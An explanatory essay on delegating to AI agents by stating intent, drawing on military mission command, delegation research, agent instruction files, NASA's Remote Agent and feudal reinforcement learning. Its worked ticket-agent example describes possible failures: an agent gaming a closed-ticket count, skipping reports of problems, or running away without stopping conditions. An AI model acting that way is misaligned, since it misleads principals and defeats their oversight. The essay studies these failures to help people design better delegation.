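# Delegating to autonomous subsystems by stating intent instead of monitoring details

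## What it means to delegate by stating an intent

A person or organisation delegates by stating an intent when they say what result they want and why, and let whoever does the work choose the method. Armies have had rules for the practice since the nineteenth century. Operators of uncrewed vehicles rely on it when they cannot steer continuously, and the companies that make AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with little supervision) now recommend it to their customers.

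Suppose a support manager gives an AI agent the job of clearing several thousand unanswered customer tickets. The manager could write out every step, such as opening the oldest ticket, looking up the order, and sending one reply if the parcel is late and another if it is lost, but this requires foreseeing every kind of ticket. The manager could instead watch every step and approve each reply before it goes out, but that takes nearly as long as answering the tickets. Or the manager could state the intent, telling the agent to clear the backlog because customers are waiting weeks for answers and some are leaving. This takes a minute, but the manager no longer knows exactly what the agent will do.

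The *principal* is the party for whom the work is done, in this case the company, on whose behalf the manager acts. The *subordinate* is the agent that does the work, which can be a person or an autonomous system. The *intent* is the outcome the principal wants and the reason for wanting it. Here, the company wants customers to get their answers soon enough to stay. The *stated intent* is what the manager typed, which includes only as much of the intent as the manager put into words. The *working objective* is the goal or measure that actually guides the agent's choices. It may match the intent, or it may be the number of open tickets, which an agent can bring down to zero without helping anybody. *Discretion* is the range of choices the agent may make without asking, such as whether to issue a refund. *Monitoring* means checking the agent's actions or results, during the work or after it.

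### Open and closed delegation

Research on software agents distinguishes fairly precisely between prescribing the steps and asking for the result. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), Falcone and Castelfranchi defined a task as a pair τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the state of the world that results from it. They write Delegates(A B τ) when A needs or wants B to do τ and counts on it in A's own plan. Whoever delegates an action also delegates some result of it, and whoever delegates a result also delegates at least one action that produces it, even without knowing which one.

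Delegation is closed when the principal specifies the task completely and expects only the execution of elementary actions, as in "send this apology to these 200 customers". It is open when the principal leaves the specification incomplete by handing over an abstract action or just a result, as in "clear the backlog". Most real instructions fall somewhere between, and the definition allows for any intermediate level. Falcone and Castelfranchi also count as open a command of the form "if it is the case, do τ", where the subordinate has to work out what the case is. For example, a manager who writes "offer a refund where appropriate" specifies the action but leaves the subordinate to decide when it applies.

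A subordinate given an open task must also search for a plan, apply it, and sometimes decide between alternatives. It has discretion to the extent that such decisions fall to it. Leaving the method open does not by itself determine how much checking the work needs. According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, the principal can keep the checks, give them to a third party, leave them to the subordinate or do without them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, also treats autonomy and monitoring as separate axes, and lists continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring as options. So the manager could let the ticket agent choose its method and still read every reply.

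### Why principals leave the method open

Falcone and Castelfranchi put more weight on the principal's ignorance of the world than on the more obvious reasons for open delegation, which are lack of skill and the wish to save effort. A principal who could do the job well may still lack the local, current knowledge that a full specification would need. The support manager does not know that 300 of the tickets concern one faulty batch of kettles, or that the courier's tracking page went down on Tuesday. Whoever opens the tickets will find out, but an instruction written on Monday could not have included these facts because nobody knew them yet.

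Delay makes this worse. If news takes time to reach the principal and orders take time to come back, each order responds to a situation that has already passed. The US Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), a manual on command and control, reprints a rule from the Army's 1905 regulations that told officers to avoid detailed instructions when an order would take long to arrive, or when its author could not forecast the circumstances. They were to stress the objective and "leave open the means to be employed".

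Attention is also limited, so even a principal with perfect and instant information can make only so many decisions in a day. The US Army bases its approach partly on the view that nobody can keep up with the number of decisions that combat demands. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought that a commander who keeps intervening takes over other people's work and ends up unable to finish his own. Organisation theorists call the number of workers one manager can handle the span of control. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or an unacceptable error rate.

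Falcone and Castelfranchi note a drawback of open delegation. The better a subordinate is at solving problems and choosing between alternatives, the more likely it is to deliver something the principal didn't expect, though sometimes the result will be better than what was requested. The reasons for openness can also weaken, because a principal who can watch the work live and reach the subordinate quickly knows more and can respond sooner, an issue the German army debated for decades.

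### From Prussian mission-type tactics to commander's intent

The German word for the practice is *Auftragstaktik*, usually translated as mission-type tactics or mission command. David Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, following research by Stephan Leistenschneider, traces it to a Prussian cabinet order of December 1858 that told generals to oppose premature intervention by superiors. *Auftragstaktik* (Nelsen, 1987) describes a practical reason for it that emerged in the wars of 1866 and 1870–71. Deadlier weapons forced Prussian units to spread out, so senior commanders could no longer see or control them in detail. Captains and lieutenants had to make decisions they hadn't been trained to make, often with disastrous results. In response, the army stated in its 1888 infantry drill regulations that commanders should give general directions about what to do and leave subordinates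 free to decide how.

A group of officers known as the "normal-tacticians" disagreed. They held that a modern infantry attack was too complex to decentralise and that troops needed uniform, drilled procedures. According to Stahel, the theoretical argument ended only after the German army had studied the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War and put the principle into its drill regulations again in 1906.

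The idea entered American doctrine as "commander's intent" in August 1982, when the US Army issued a new edition of its field manual FM 100-5, *Operations*. The manual argues that commanders should not try to control every action, because they cannot foresee every event or send instructions for it. Instead, they should issue "mission orders" that state what they want done and why. If events overtake the orders and the subordinate cannot reach the commander, the subordinate "must act as he knows his commander would" and report as soon as possible. The definition in force in 2019 has the same aim. It describes commander's intent as a concise expression of an operation's purpose and desired end state that lets subordinates achieve the result without further orders, even when the plan fails.

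Commanders who delegated this way still monitored their subordinates. The 1982 manual requires commanders to follow up, assess progress and adjust tasks. Nelsen describes German commanders as staying well forward, visiting their subordinates often and stepping in when someone was doing something clearly unsound.

Historians disagree about how far the German army followed its own doctrine of delegation. Nelsen thinks the army had absorbed the spirit of 1888 by 1914 and applied it fully, with good results, in the opening campaigns of the First World War. Boff (2018), in *Don't Believe All Those Stories About The Germans And Mission Command*, calls this a fiction for anything above the lowest levels. He says supreme headquarters swung between central control and abdication in 1914, and seriously delegated for only a few months from August 1916. Later in the war, General Erich Ludendorff was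 telling front-line divisions where to place individual anti-tank batteries. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Nelsen is mostly concerned with junior leaders, and Boff allows that the method might have worked for platoons and companies.

Evidence from the Second World War complicates both. Stahel reports a study by Marco Sigg of three German divisions, which found that independent action at the tactical level was the exception. A training document from 1944 put deviation from orders at 5 per cent. Better radios and leading from the front let commanders direct their subordinates closely, which left little need for independence. Sigg's divisions were largely on the defensive on the Eastern Front in 1942–43, so the finding may not hold for an army on the attack. Higher-ranking generals, by contrast, used their freedom to go well beyond their orders, and at times against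 the intent behind them, partly out of ambition and rivalry. Stahel concludes that there was never a golden age of *Auftragstaktik*.

The German record is weak evidence that stating an intent produces better results, because it is often unclear whether anyone was doing so. The record does suggest that principals take discretion back once they can easily monitor their subordinates, and that some subordinates will use whatever discretion they have for their own purposes.

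### Uncrewed vehicles and AI agents

Delay is an old problem, but it is acute for an uncrewed vehicle because its radio link may be slow, jammed or absent. The US vessel *Sea Hunter*, which tracks submarines, sails with only sparse remote supervision. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) cites the vessel in arguing that the armed forces should direct AI agents by commander's intent, and should judge them by whether they carry on within that intent when they lose contact. Nichols is a US Air Force cyber officer, but his practical experience of commanding agents comes from a hobby project in which agents running on computers in his basement search for underpriced hardware. His article states the idea clearly, but it is not strong evidence that the idea works in the field.

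Stating an intent has become the ordinary way to instruct agents that run on language models. For work that can proceed without supervision, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* advises developers to specify the outcome they want and the decisions that need the user's input. Its sample wording tells the model to stop and ask only if the scope changes significantly, something concretely blocks it, the user has to resolve a decision, or the next action is irreversible or destructive. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends giving the reason along with the request, because the model tends to perform better when it knows the purpose of a task. The suggested template names the larger project, the people it is for and what the output will enable them to do. A user could tell the ticket agent, for example, that the support team needs an empty queue before a sale that starts in ten days.

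Both companies also warn against prescribing too much. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* says that step-by-step instructions left over from older prompts can narrow the model's search for a solution. Anthropic has found that instructions written for earlier models can lower output quality, but it gives no figure for the size of the effect. If the effect is real, it is another reason for open delegation, because even a principal who could write out all the steps may get worse work by doing so.

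The principal can be an AI agent too. An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a task into parts and gives each part to another agent, called a *subagent*. The ticket agent might pass billing questions to one subagent and delivery complaints to another, and would then have to state its own intent to each.

### The case for watching less

Ignorance, delay and scarce attention explain why a principal should not dictate the method. They do not show that the result will be right, and so they give the support manager no licence to stop reading the replies. For that, four premises have to hold:

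1. The statement covers what matters. Everything the principal cares about, and that the subordinate's choices could affect, is in the statement or follows from it.
2. The subordinate understands the statement as the principal meant it.
3. The subordinate adopts the statement as its working objective.
4. The subordinate is competent. It can find a method that achieves the objective, carry it out, and notice when it is failing.

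If all four are true and the manager dislikes a reply picked at random, the most likely explanation is that the agent knows something the manager doesn't. The agent is working towards the result the manager wants, is good at the job, and has read thousands of tickets that the manager hasn't. Reading every reply would catch few errors and use up the time that delegating was supposed to save. The manager still has some reasons to check, because a competent agent can have bad luck and the manager can change their mind. But for those purposes the manager mostly needs to know the results and seldom needs to see each step.

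The military tradition supports some of these premises better than others. The US Army's principles of mission command include competence, shared understanding and a clear commander's intent, which correspond roughly to the fourth, second and first premises. None of the principles covers adoption directly. The closest is mutual trust, which, according to the manual, people are expected to build over time through shared experience. Falcone and Castelfranchi define adoption as B having a goal because A has it, and only for as long as A does. They explicitly set aside the case of a subordinate with goals of its own. Economists have studied that case at length as the principal-agent problem, in which the agent has different motivations from the principal and may withhold information. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a similar problem can arise with an AI system that has no hidden agenda,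 because an imperfectly specified reward can pull its behaviour away from what its designers wanted.

Each premise can fail while the other three hold. The manager may forget to mention that the legal department needs some of the old complaints kept open, and a capable, faithful agent closes them. The manager may ask the agent to "resolve" every ticket, meaning that the customer has a solution, while the agent takes the word to mean changing the status field. An agent may understand the request and still choose whatever raises the number of tickets closed per hour, because its training rewarded that number. Or it may pursue the right aim but get the refund rules wrong. The manager could see an empty queue in all four cases, yet the fixes have little in common. For example, a fuller statement would have kept the legal department's complaints open, but it would not correct an agent that is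 trying to raise its hourly count.

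## What a statement of intent contains

The support manager can word the same job in several ways, each requiring something different of the ticket agent. Miller distinguished five ways in *Delegation Architectures*, while designing systems for directing uncrewed military vehicles. A principal can give a goal, a plan, a prohibition, a stipulation (something that must happen along the way) or a "policy", Miller's word for a statement of priorities.

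| What the principal gives | The subordinate's duty | The ticket task in this form | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: a state of the world to bring about | Achieve it by any available means, or report being unable to | "By Friday, no customer should have been waiting more than two days for an answer." | The whole method, including which tickets to take first and what to offer |
| Plan: a series of actions | Follow it whatever the outcome, or report being unable to | "Starting with the oldest ticket, look up the order, send the standard apology and close the ticket." | Very little, even when a customer needs more than an apology |
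| Prohibition: actions or states to avoid | Avoid them if possible, and report if not | "Do not close any ticket that the legal department has marked." | Everything else, including whether to do any work at all |
| Stipulation: actions or states to include | Perform or achieve them if possible, and report if not | "Offer a replacement to everyone who bought a kettle from the faulty batch." | How to make the offer, and what to do about the other tickets |
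| Policy: the value of different outcomes | Get as much value as possible | "A closed ticket earns 1 point, and answering a priority customer earns 5 more." | Which tickets to take, how to answer them, and how to treat anything without a score |

A goal and a plan can sound alike. In Miller's example, pilots are told either to destroy an airfield (a goal) or to fly an "airfield denial" mission (a plan). If another unit has already destroyed the airfield, only the pilots given the plan still have to fly.

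A plan can also be very abstract. "Airfield denial" leaves almost every decision to the pilots, which makes it open delegation in Falcone and Castelfranchi's sense. In Miller's prototype, the operator adds four stipulations (a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point), and planning software works out the rest. The instruction can be this short because both sides already share a model of such a mission, with an approach, an attack and a return.

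Every kind except the policy comes with a duty to report failure. An agent maximising a score always has a best available option, so it may continue without reporting a problem even when that option is bad. The manager can guard against this by adding a minimum goal, such as answering every customer by Friday.

### Priorities as a scoring rule

Miller recommends a policy when the principal has no single result in mind, or has to give instructions long before anyone knows what will happen. The principal can still say which outcomes are better than others, and by how much.

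Each rule in a policy describes a feature of an outcome and gives it a value, which can be negative. To choose between two courses of action, the subordinate predicts the outcome of each, adds up the values of the rules that apply, and takes the higher total. Under the ticket policy, if the agent closes *n* tickets and *p* of them belong to priority customers, the outcome is worth

*V* = *n* + 5*p*.

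Suppose the agent has time for one of two plans today. Plan A closes 30 easy tickets and answers no priority customers, so it scores 30. Plan B closes only 12 tickets, but four of them are for priority customers, so it scores 12 + (5 × 4) = 32 and the agent chooses it. If the manager lowers the weight on each priority customer from 5 to 4, Plan B scores 28 and the agent switches to Plan A. The plans tie at a weight of 4.5, because Plan B gives up 18 tickets to answer four priority customers, and 18 ÷ 4 = 4.5. Few managers could say whether a priority customer is worth 4.4 extra tickets or 4.6, but the agent would choose Plan A at 4.4 and Plan B at 4.6.

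Miller and colleagues built a system like this for allocating communications bandwidth on a battlefield. The commander gives each type of request an importance, based on who wants the information and on its source, destination and subject. Any request for weather information might get 0.2, while a reconnaissance task's request for weather information from a particular satellite to a particular division might get 0.8. Because the second request fits both rules, the commander lists the rules in order, usually with the most specific first, and the software applies the first match. The manager could write the ticket policy the same way. With "priority customer, 6 points" listed above "any ticket, 1 point", the totals for Plans A and B stay the same.

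The system can also give partial credit. The importance of a request sets the maximum score, and the system awards fewer points if the information arrives late or at a lower resolution than the user wanted. The ticket policy gives no partial credit, so a curt reply that closes a ticket earns as many points as one that solves the problem. Anything the manager forgets to score has no effect on the total, which makes the policy what economists call an incomplete contract.

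Miller describes this work as a proof of concept that has not been rigorously tested with human operators. It shows that a computer can apply a commander's priorities, but not that commanders get better results by writing those priorities as numbers.

### Weights or a strict ranking

Some military writers want the commander to rank aims instead of weighing them. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Angus Fletcher, a professor of story science, and Tom Gaines, an army signal officer, argue that an intent should consist of one critical action and the reason for it. They warn against orders like "Take that hill, and don't lose any soldiers", which they call dueling priorities. The subordinate may be unable to do both, and the commander has avoided responsibility for the choice. Fletcher and Gaines want the commander to decide whether the order is to take the hill with as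 few losses as possible, or to take it only if no soldiers will be lost.

Under a strict ranking, the subordinate compares plans on the top priority and looks at the next one only to break a tie. If the manager ranks priority customers above the number of tickets closed, Plan B beats Plan A however many easy tickets Plan A closes. The manager doesn't have to choose between 4 and 5. Under the weighted policy, seven ordinary tickets are worth more than one priority customer. That may be acceptable for priority customers, but the manager probably wants a legal hold to come before any number of closed tickets.

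A strict ranking can lead to absurd sacrifices. If one priority customer has a dispute that would take all day, the agent must work on it even if it could answer 30 ordinary customers instead. As long as priority tickets keep arriving, nobody else gets an answer. Similarly, a commander who ranked taking the hill first and meant it literally would accept any number of deaths to take it.

Fletcher and Gaines rely on the stated reason to prevent some of this. A leader who knows the hill is meant to provide cover for a unit below can take a different hill if it gives better cover, or no hill at all if the unit has moved on. But if the unit is still there, the leader can't tell from the reason alone how many lives the cover is worth.

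Weights do give an answer, because they let a large gain in one aim make up for a small loss in another. But somebody has to choose the weights, and those that work on an ordinary day may work badly when the queue is ten times as long. Fletcher and Gaines based their advice on observations of special operations teams, and they report testing their training method in trials. Their article gives no results that compare ranked orders with weighted ones, so the choice between them rests mostly on argument.

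A principal can also use both. The manager could forbid the agent to touch the legal department's tickets and use weights for the rest. A ranking seems safe when the subordinate can satisfy the top priority and move on, as in "answer today's six priority customers, then clear as many others as you can". Weights are more useful when the aims conflict throughout the day.

### What commanders write

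Commanders rarely write their intent as a formula. The US Army lets them include the operation's purpose, its key tasks and the conditions that define the end state. It advises that a statement longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember the statement. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decision-making, collected 97 real intent statements, which ran from 21 to 484 words, with most between about 76 and 200.

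Klein also identified seven types of information that help someone understand what another person wants. Batista (2008), in *Mindreading (Leadership and Conveying Intention)*, lists them:

1. the purpose, meaning the larger goals that the task serves
2. the objective, or what the result should look like
3. the steps to take, in order
4. the rationale, or why the principal chose this plan
5. decisions that the subordinate will probably face
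6. anti-goals, meaning results to avoid
7. constraints, and anything else to bear in mind

Several of these match Miller's categories. An objective is a goal, a sequence of steps is a plan, and anti-goals are prohibitions. Miller's list has no separate place for the purpose or the rationale. A ticket agent given only the goal will keep working towards it after it has stopped being useful. Including the fact that customers are leaving because of slow answers gives the agent some chance of detecting that the goal no longer helps.

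All but one of the 35 statements of intent that Klein examined described the desired outcome. The more common problem seems to be that the outcome is hard to find among other details. One brigade commander, on exercise at the US Army's National Training Center in California, took pride in writing clear statements of intent. One of these statements began with the operation's purpose, which was to protect the corps's rear and the build-up of the forces that would follow. Most of the rest described the method, including which battalion would infiltrate to secure which hill, how the main force would fix and envelop the enemy's advance guard, and what the artillery, aircraft and mines would do. Under the statement's wording, a subordinate who could not carry out one of these steps would have failed to meet the commander's intent.

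At a later briefing, a battalion commander asked exactly what the battalion's mission was. The brigade commander, somewhat frustrated, pointed to one task and said that if the battalion got it wrong, another task force could not get through. This was arguably the better statement of intent, because it gave a priority and a reason in a couple of sentences. It worked partly because the listener had already seen the plan and knew which task was meant. It would have meant little to a newcomer or an AI agent without the plan.

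Ulysses Grant's letter to William Sherman of April 1864, which the US Army reprints, is both brief and complete. Grant told Sherman to move against Joseph Johnston's army, break it up, and get as far as possible into the enemy's interior, damaging its war resources on the way. He did not lay down a plan of campaign and promised to "leave you free to execute it in your own way", but he asked Sherman to submit a plan as early as possible.

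### How much method is too much

American officers had some excuse for mixing intent with method, because the army kept changing its guidance, as *Initiative and Intent* (Ryan, 1997) describes. In 1988 the army's training command told commanders to explain why they had assigned the mission, what results they expected and, in broad terms, how they pictured achieving them. The 1993 field manual reduced this to the purpose and the end state, and warned commanders against summarising the concept of operations, which is the plan for how the units will work together. Many commanders kept using a format from the army's staff college that also had headings for method and risk. One of the generals responsible for doctrine thought their statements were too long and unfocused, and a new manual in 1997 explicitly excluded method.

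The 1997 manual called for "key tasks" instead, meaning things the force must do to succeed whichever course of action it follows. Ryan worried that the word "task" would tempt commanders to specify the method again. For example, an officer might write that the force must breach the enemy's defences, destroy the reserve and pass the main force through. Ryan rewrote the same intent as results, so that the force must open a flank through which the main force can reach the enemy's rear and must prevent a counterattack from the west. A subordinate who finds an undefended road can follow the second version without breaching the enemy's defences.

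The principal can test a statement of intent by imagining that the planned method is dropped and asking whether the statement still describes something worth having. "Send the late-parcel template to everyone waiting on the courier" fails this test if the template turns out to be wrong, but "Everyone with a late parcel should know when it will arrive" still passes.

The test doesn't permanently sort things into results and methods, because most results are also a means to something else. The Marine Corps Association's *Commanders Intent Defined* recommends opening with "Final result desired is", followed by the result and the reason for it. In one of its examples, the result is to destroy enemy radar equipment, and the reason is to prevent early detection of air attacks. But destroying the radar is also a method of preventing detection, and cutting its power might work just as well. Clearing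 the backlog is likewise a method of keeping customers.

Going further up this chain gives the subordinate more freedom, and eventually too much. An agent told only to "keep our customers" might start offering discounts or rewriting the returns policy. Statements also get longer when their writers try to cover every level above them. Observers at an army training centre, writing for the Center for Army Lessons Learned, found that company commanders wrote long statements because they mirrored those of the battalion and brigade, which dealt with matters beyond a company's scope. A workable compromise is to state a result that the subordinate has the authority and means to achieve, plus the reason one level up.

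Some instructions about method are still necessary. The US Army gives the example of an air assault, in which the flight and landing need precise synchronisation but the ground manoeuvre afterwards needs less detail. If the warehouse can process replacements only between two and four o'clock, the manager should tell the ticket agent so. Keeping such requirements separate from the intent helps the agent know what still applies when the plan fails. Miller thinks that more specific instructions generally bring a principal closer to the desired result, though not always. This is plausible when the principal knows more than the subordinate about the step, as the manager does about the warehouse's hours.

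### Written instructions for AI agents

The best-studied written instructions for AI agents are the files programmers keep in their projects to tell a coding agent how to work there. The agent reads the file at the start of a session. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li et al., 2025) collected 2,303 of these files. The median length was 535 words for GitHub Copilot, 485 for Claude Code and about 336 for OpenAI Codex, so a typical Claude Code file is as long as the longest statement in Klein's collection.

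Most of the content is procedure. In a sample of 332 files, 76 per cent covered testing, 71 per cent gave implementation details and only 15 per cent covered security. The files tend to grow. The median change to a Claude Code file added 57 words, and median deletions were below 15 words for all three tools. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,387 files in four formats. On average across the formats, 81 per cent of files contained lists of dos and don'ts, which Miller would call stipulations and prohibitions, and 39 per cent contained an overview of the project.

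These files are only roughly comparable to military intent, because they hold standing rules and the user normally states each task separately. They are closer to a unit's standard procedures, which the US Army tells commanders not to repeat in their orders. Still, the files may do some harm. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites an experiment at ETH Zurich in which they tended to lower agents' success rate and raised running costs by more than 20 per cent. The experiment did not isolate the features responsible, so it doesn't show that prescribing too much method was the cause.

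Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, complain that developers bury decisions about an agent's authority in prompts and software settings. They propose a separate document called an Agentic Delegation Policy, using "policy" more broadly than Miller does. It has six parts:

- **Purpose:** the task, the criteria for success and the conditions for stopping.
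- **Authority:** what the agent may do, and with how much oversight.
- **Information and memory:** which sources to trust, and what to remember and for how long.
- **Coordination:** when to ask a question, hand over the work or call in a human.
- **Assurance:** the checks, logs and adversarial tests.
- **Evolution:** what to retest when the model or its tools change.

The purpose part most resembles a commander's intent, but its stopping conditions are unusual. They can include a deadline, a maximum number of attempts or a level of uncertainty. Arora and colleagues argue that leaving them out is a common cause of runaway behaviour, since an agent without a limit may keep trying.

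The authority part sorts actions into three tiers. In their example, a system that prepares hospital patients for discharge may read charts and compare medication lists on its own. It may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician has to approve them. It may never sign a discharge order or change a standing prescription. Similarly, the ticket agent might be allowed to answer questions freely and propose refunds for approval, but forbidden to delete a customer's account. The middle tier is useful because a plain prohibition on refunds would stop the agent from even suggesting one.

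Arora and colleagues developed the format with advice from two senior practitioners and have not yet tested it on real systems. They expect developers can already turn some parts directly into software controls, such as lists of permitted tools and points where a human must approve. Purpose is harder to convert, and they think it needs a richer notation that nobody has developed. Software may therefore enforce the limits on an agent's authority while the agent's purpose remains text for the model to interpret.

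Annett and Giordano (2026) want to encode the purpose as well. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, an article in Breaking Defense, they argue that asking a human to approve a strike comes too late, because the software has already positioned forces and ranked targets. Asking at every step, they say, would give up the speed that makes AI attractive. They propose translating the commander's intent into constraints and weighting functions that shape the system's behaviour throughout.

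Their model borrows from signal processing and treats an agent's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f). Low frequencies represent things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent and long-term objectives, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each frequency according to the mission's priorities, the acceptable risk and the conditions. Applying W(f) to A(f) gives S(f), the agent's actual behaviour. For example, a low weight on the high frequencies would make a drone slower to abandon its mission for a new target.

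These weights control how strongly the system expresses different kinds of behaviour. Unlike the points in Miller's policy, they do not directly compare the value of two outcomes. Annett and Giordano give no worked example of turning a commander's sentence into a weighting function and report no test, so the proposal is still far from something a commander could use.

The two proposals would handle a hard case differently. Suppose a priority customer threatens to leave unless the company refunds £200. Under an Agentic Delegation Policy that puts refunds in the middle tier, the agent would draft the refund and wait for the manager. An agent with suitable weights and constraints could decide immediately, but only if someone had chosen values that led to a sensible decision on a request nobody had foreseen.

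## How a stated intent becomes a subsystem's working objective

The manager's written intent to clear the backlog becomes the ticket agent's goal only if it affects what the agent does next. It should keep doing so only while the company still wants the backlog cleared. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this adoption, meaning that the subordinate has a goal only because, and only while, the principal has it.

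### What counts as adoption

Suppose the company sells its kettle business on Wednesday, and the buyer wants to answer the open kettle tickets itself. An agent that had adopted the company's goal would stop answering those tickets once it learned of the sale, because the company no longer wants the agent to answer them.

Other subordinates might have written the same replies on Tuesday but would behave differently now. One that merely obeys the order "answer the kettle tickets" would continue until somebody withdrew the order, and one paid per closed ticket would continue until the payments stopped. A volunteer who runs a forum for kettle owners and answers questions there for pleasure would have no reason to stop, because the volunteer wanted the same result as the company but not because the company wanted it.

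The manager can still count on the volunteer. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this weak delegation, in which A expects B to do something anyway and plans around it, without any request or agreement. Strict delegation requires an agreement, after which both sides believe that A wants the task done and is relying on B, that B can do it, and that B has committed to A. The volunteer has made no such commitment, so he or she doesn't owe the company any warning before going on holiday.

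These definitions refer to beliefs and intentions, which software may not have. A principal can still test the subordinate's behaviour by changing or cancelling the goal and seeing whether the subordinate's choices change too. The test is fair only if the subordinate can find out about the change.

### Planning towards a goal

A planner is a program that searches for a series of actions leading from the current situation to a goal. It uses a model of what each action requires and causes.

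Miller's prototype for uncrewed aircraft contains such a planner. When the operator selects "airfield denial", the planner looks up the ways of doing each part of the mission in the model it shares with the operator. For example, the aircraft can approach in formation or dispersed, but either way they must take off and then fly to one or more locations. The planner keeps breaking tasks down until it reaches actions that the aircraft's control software can carry out. The operator can make some of these choices and then press "Finish Plan" to leave the rest to the planner. As few as five selections can produce a workable plan for several aircraft.

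The planner also checks whether the mission is possible. If the operator has chosen targets too far away for the fuel on board, the planner reports that it cannot find a viable plan, so the operator learns about the problem before any aircraft takes off.

NASA tested this approach in May 1999 on Deep Space 1, a spacecraft heading for an asteroid. A program called Remote Agent took control of some of the spacecraft's systems, including the camera and the ion engine. Operators normally sent a spacecraft detailed, timed sequences of commands. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) explains that the operators did not know the exact conditions on board, so they told Remote Agent which goals to achieve in a given period rather than what to do at each moment.

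There were only two goals in the mission profile, according to Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*. Remote Agent had to spend an hour every day on determining the spacecraft's orbit, and it had to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. It turned them into commands as follows:

1. A mission manager selected the goals for the coming period and combined them with a forecast of the spacecraft's condition.
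2. The planner began with an incomplete plan and added whatever its model required. Determining the orbit required pictures of asteroids, so the planner asked the navigation software which asteroids to photograph. The camera had to point at each one, so the planner added a turn where necessary. If a choice led to a dead end, the planner went back and tried another.
3. A program called the executive broke each task into commands and sent them one at a time, while checking that the camera stayed on.
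4. A diagnostic program compared the commands with the sensor readings, worked out what state each component was in, and reported back to the executive.

The executive treated a goal as a state to maintain for a certain time. If the goal was to keep a device on for an hour and the device went off after ten minutes, the executive would turn it back on. A conventional program would have finished its job once it sent the command "switch on". Bernard and colleagues point out that such a program follows its instructions without any information about the result they are meant to achieve.

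The experiment also tested what happened when a plan failed. The team simulated a camera stuck on when the plan called for turning it off. In such cases the executive could try another method or get a repair from the diagnostic program. If neither worked, it abandoned the plan, put the spacecraft into a safe state and requested a new plan. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* reports that the new plan left the camera on and allowed for the effect on the power supply. Four days later, Remote Agent restarted an electronics unit that seemed to have failed, and correctly traced another apparent fault to a sensor.

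This is good evidence that a planner can turn two short goals into working commands and find another method when the first one fails. It is weaker evidence that a planner can handle surprises, because the team had chosen the faults in advance and tested many variations of the scenarios on the ground. A real anomaly cut the first run short after it had met about 70 per cent of the test's objectives, and a six-hour run a little over two days later met the rest.

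Remote Agent did fairly well on the behavioural test of adoption, because operators could edit the mission profile from the ground and the next plan would pursue the new goals. But it had no access to the operators' reasons for those goals. NASA wanted the engine to run to put the spacecraft on course for its asteroid encounter in July, but the encounter was not one of the two goals. If NASA had cancelled the encounter and forgotten to edit the profile, Remote Agent would presumably have kept the engine running.

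### Rewarding a worker for its subgoal

A planner needs somebody to supply a model of its actions. In reinforcement learning, a program instead learns by trial and error which actions produce the most reward, where a reward is a number. In hierarchical versions, the program has levels, and a manager level sets a subgoal for the worker level below it and rewards the worker for reaching that subgoal.

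Dayan and Hinton, in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an early system of this kind in the 1990s. In simplified form, a worker with the subgoal *g* receives the reward

*r* = 1 if it reaches *g*, and *r* = 0 if it does not.

The manager's own goal does not appear in this rule, a principle Dayan and Hinton call reward hiding. If the manager sends the worker east and the treasure is in the west, the worker still earns its reward for going east. If the worker ignores the command and happens to find the treasure, it earns nothing. This lets the worker become good at following commands while the manager is still learning which commands to give.

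A second principle, information hiding, keeps the worker from knowing what task the manager has received from above. The level above the manager does not know how the manager completed that task. It only needs to know whether the manager succeeded and at what cost.

The worker can start without understanding its commands. It learns a value *Q*(*s*, *g*, *a*), which estimates the reward to expect from taking action *a* in situation *s* under command *g*. The command "south" is an arbitrary label at first, but after enough trials it leads the worker to favour the moves that have earned rewards under that command. According to Dayan and Hinton, the command has no meaning for the worker beyond its effect on those choices.

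Dayan and Hinton tried the system on a maze of 32 by 32 squares. They divided the maze into quarters, then each quarter into quarters, and so on, with a manager for each area. A manager could order a move in one of four directions or a search within the current area, and only the lowest level actually moved. The system was slower than ordinary reinforcement learning at first because it wasted many moves on impossible or pointless commands. Later it learned the way to the goal much faster. It showed a similar pattern after they moved the goal, since the workers already knew how to get around. Dayan and Hinton advise caution about the comparison because they made little effort to tune the learning settings.

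The division into areas also led to some poor routes, and each worker had to learn every command its manager might give, useful or not. A worker that knew the higher goal could sometimes have ignored a bad command. But the hierarchy would lose its advantage if every worker had to consider the whole problem, because each would then have as much to learn as a single undivided system.

Ahilan and Dayan (2019), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to several workers acting at once. Rewarding workers for achieving a manager's subgoals worked substantially better than giving all agents one shared reward, especially as the number of agents grew. This held only if the manager had an adequate set of subgoals to choose from.

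The orchestrators and subagents of 2026 have a similar structure, but the orchestrator usually gives the subgoal as text and normally doesn't reward the subagent during the job. The subagent was rewarded earlier, in training, which may have left it with a goal that only resembles the intended one.

### When a different objective works better

A worker in a feudal system pursues a different goal from the top-level one because the whole problem would be too hard for it. The same reasoning can apply to a single agent with no manager above it. If the agent has limited abilities, the principal may get better results by giving it an objective that differs from the principal's own.

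Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the best objective for an agent as

*r*\* = arg max E[*F*(*h*)], taken over every *r* in *R*.

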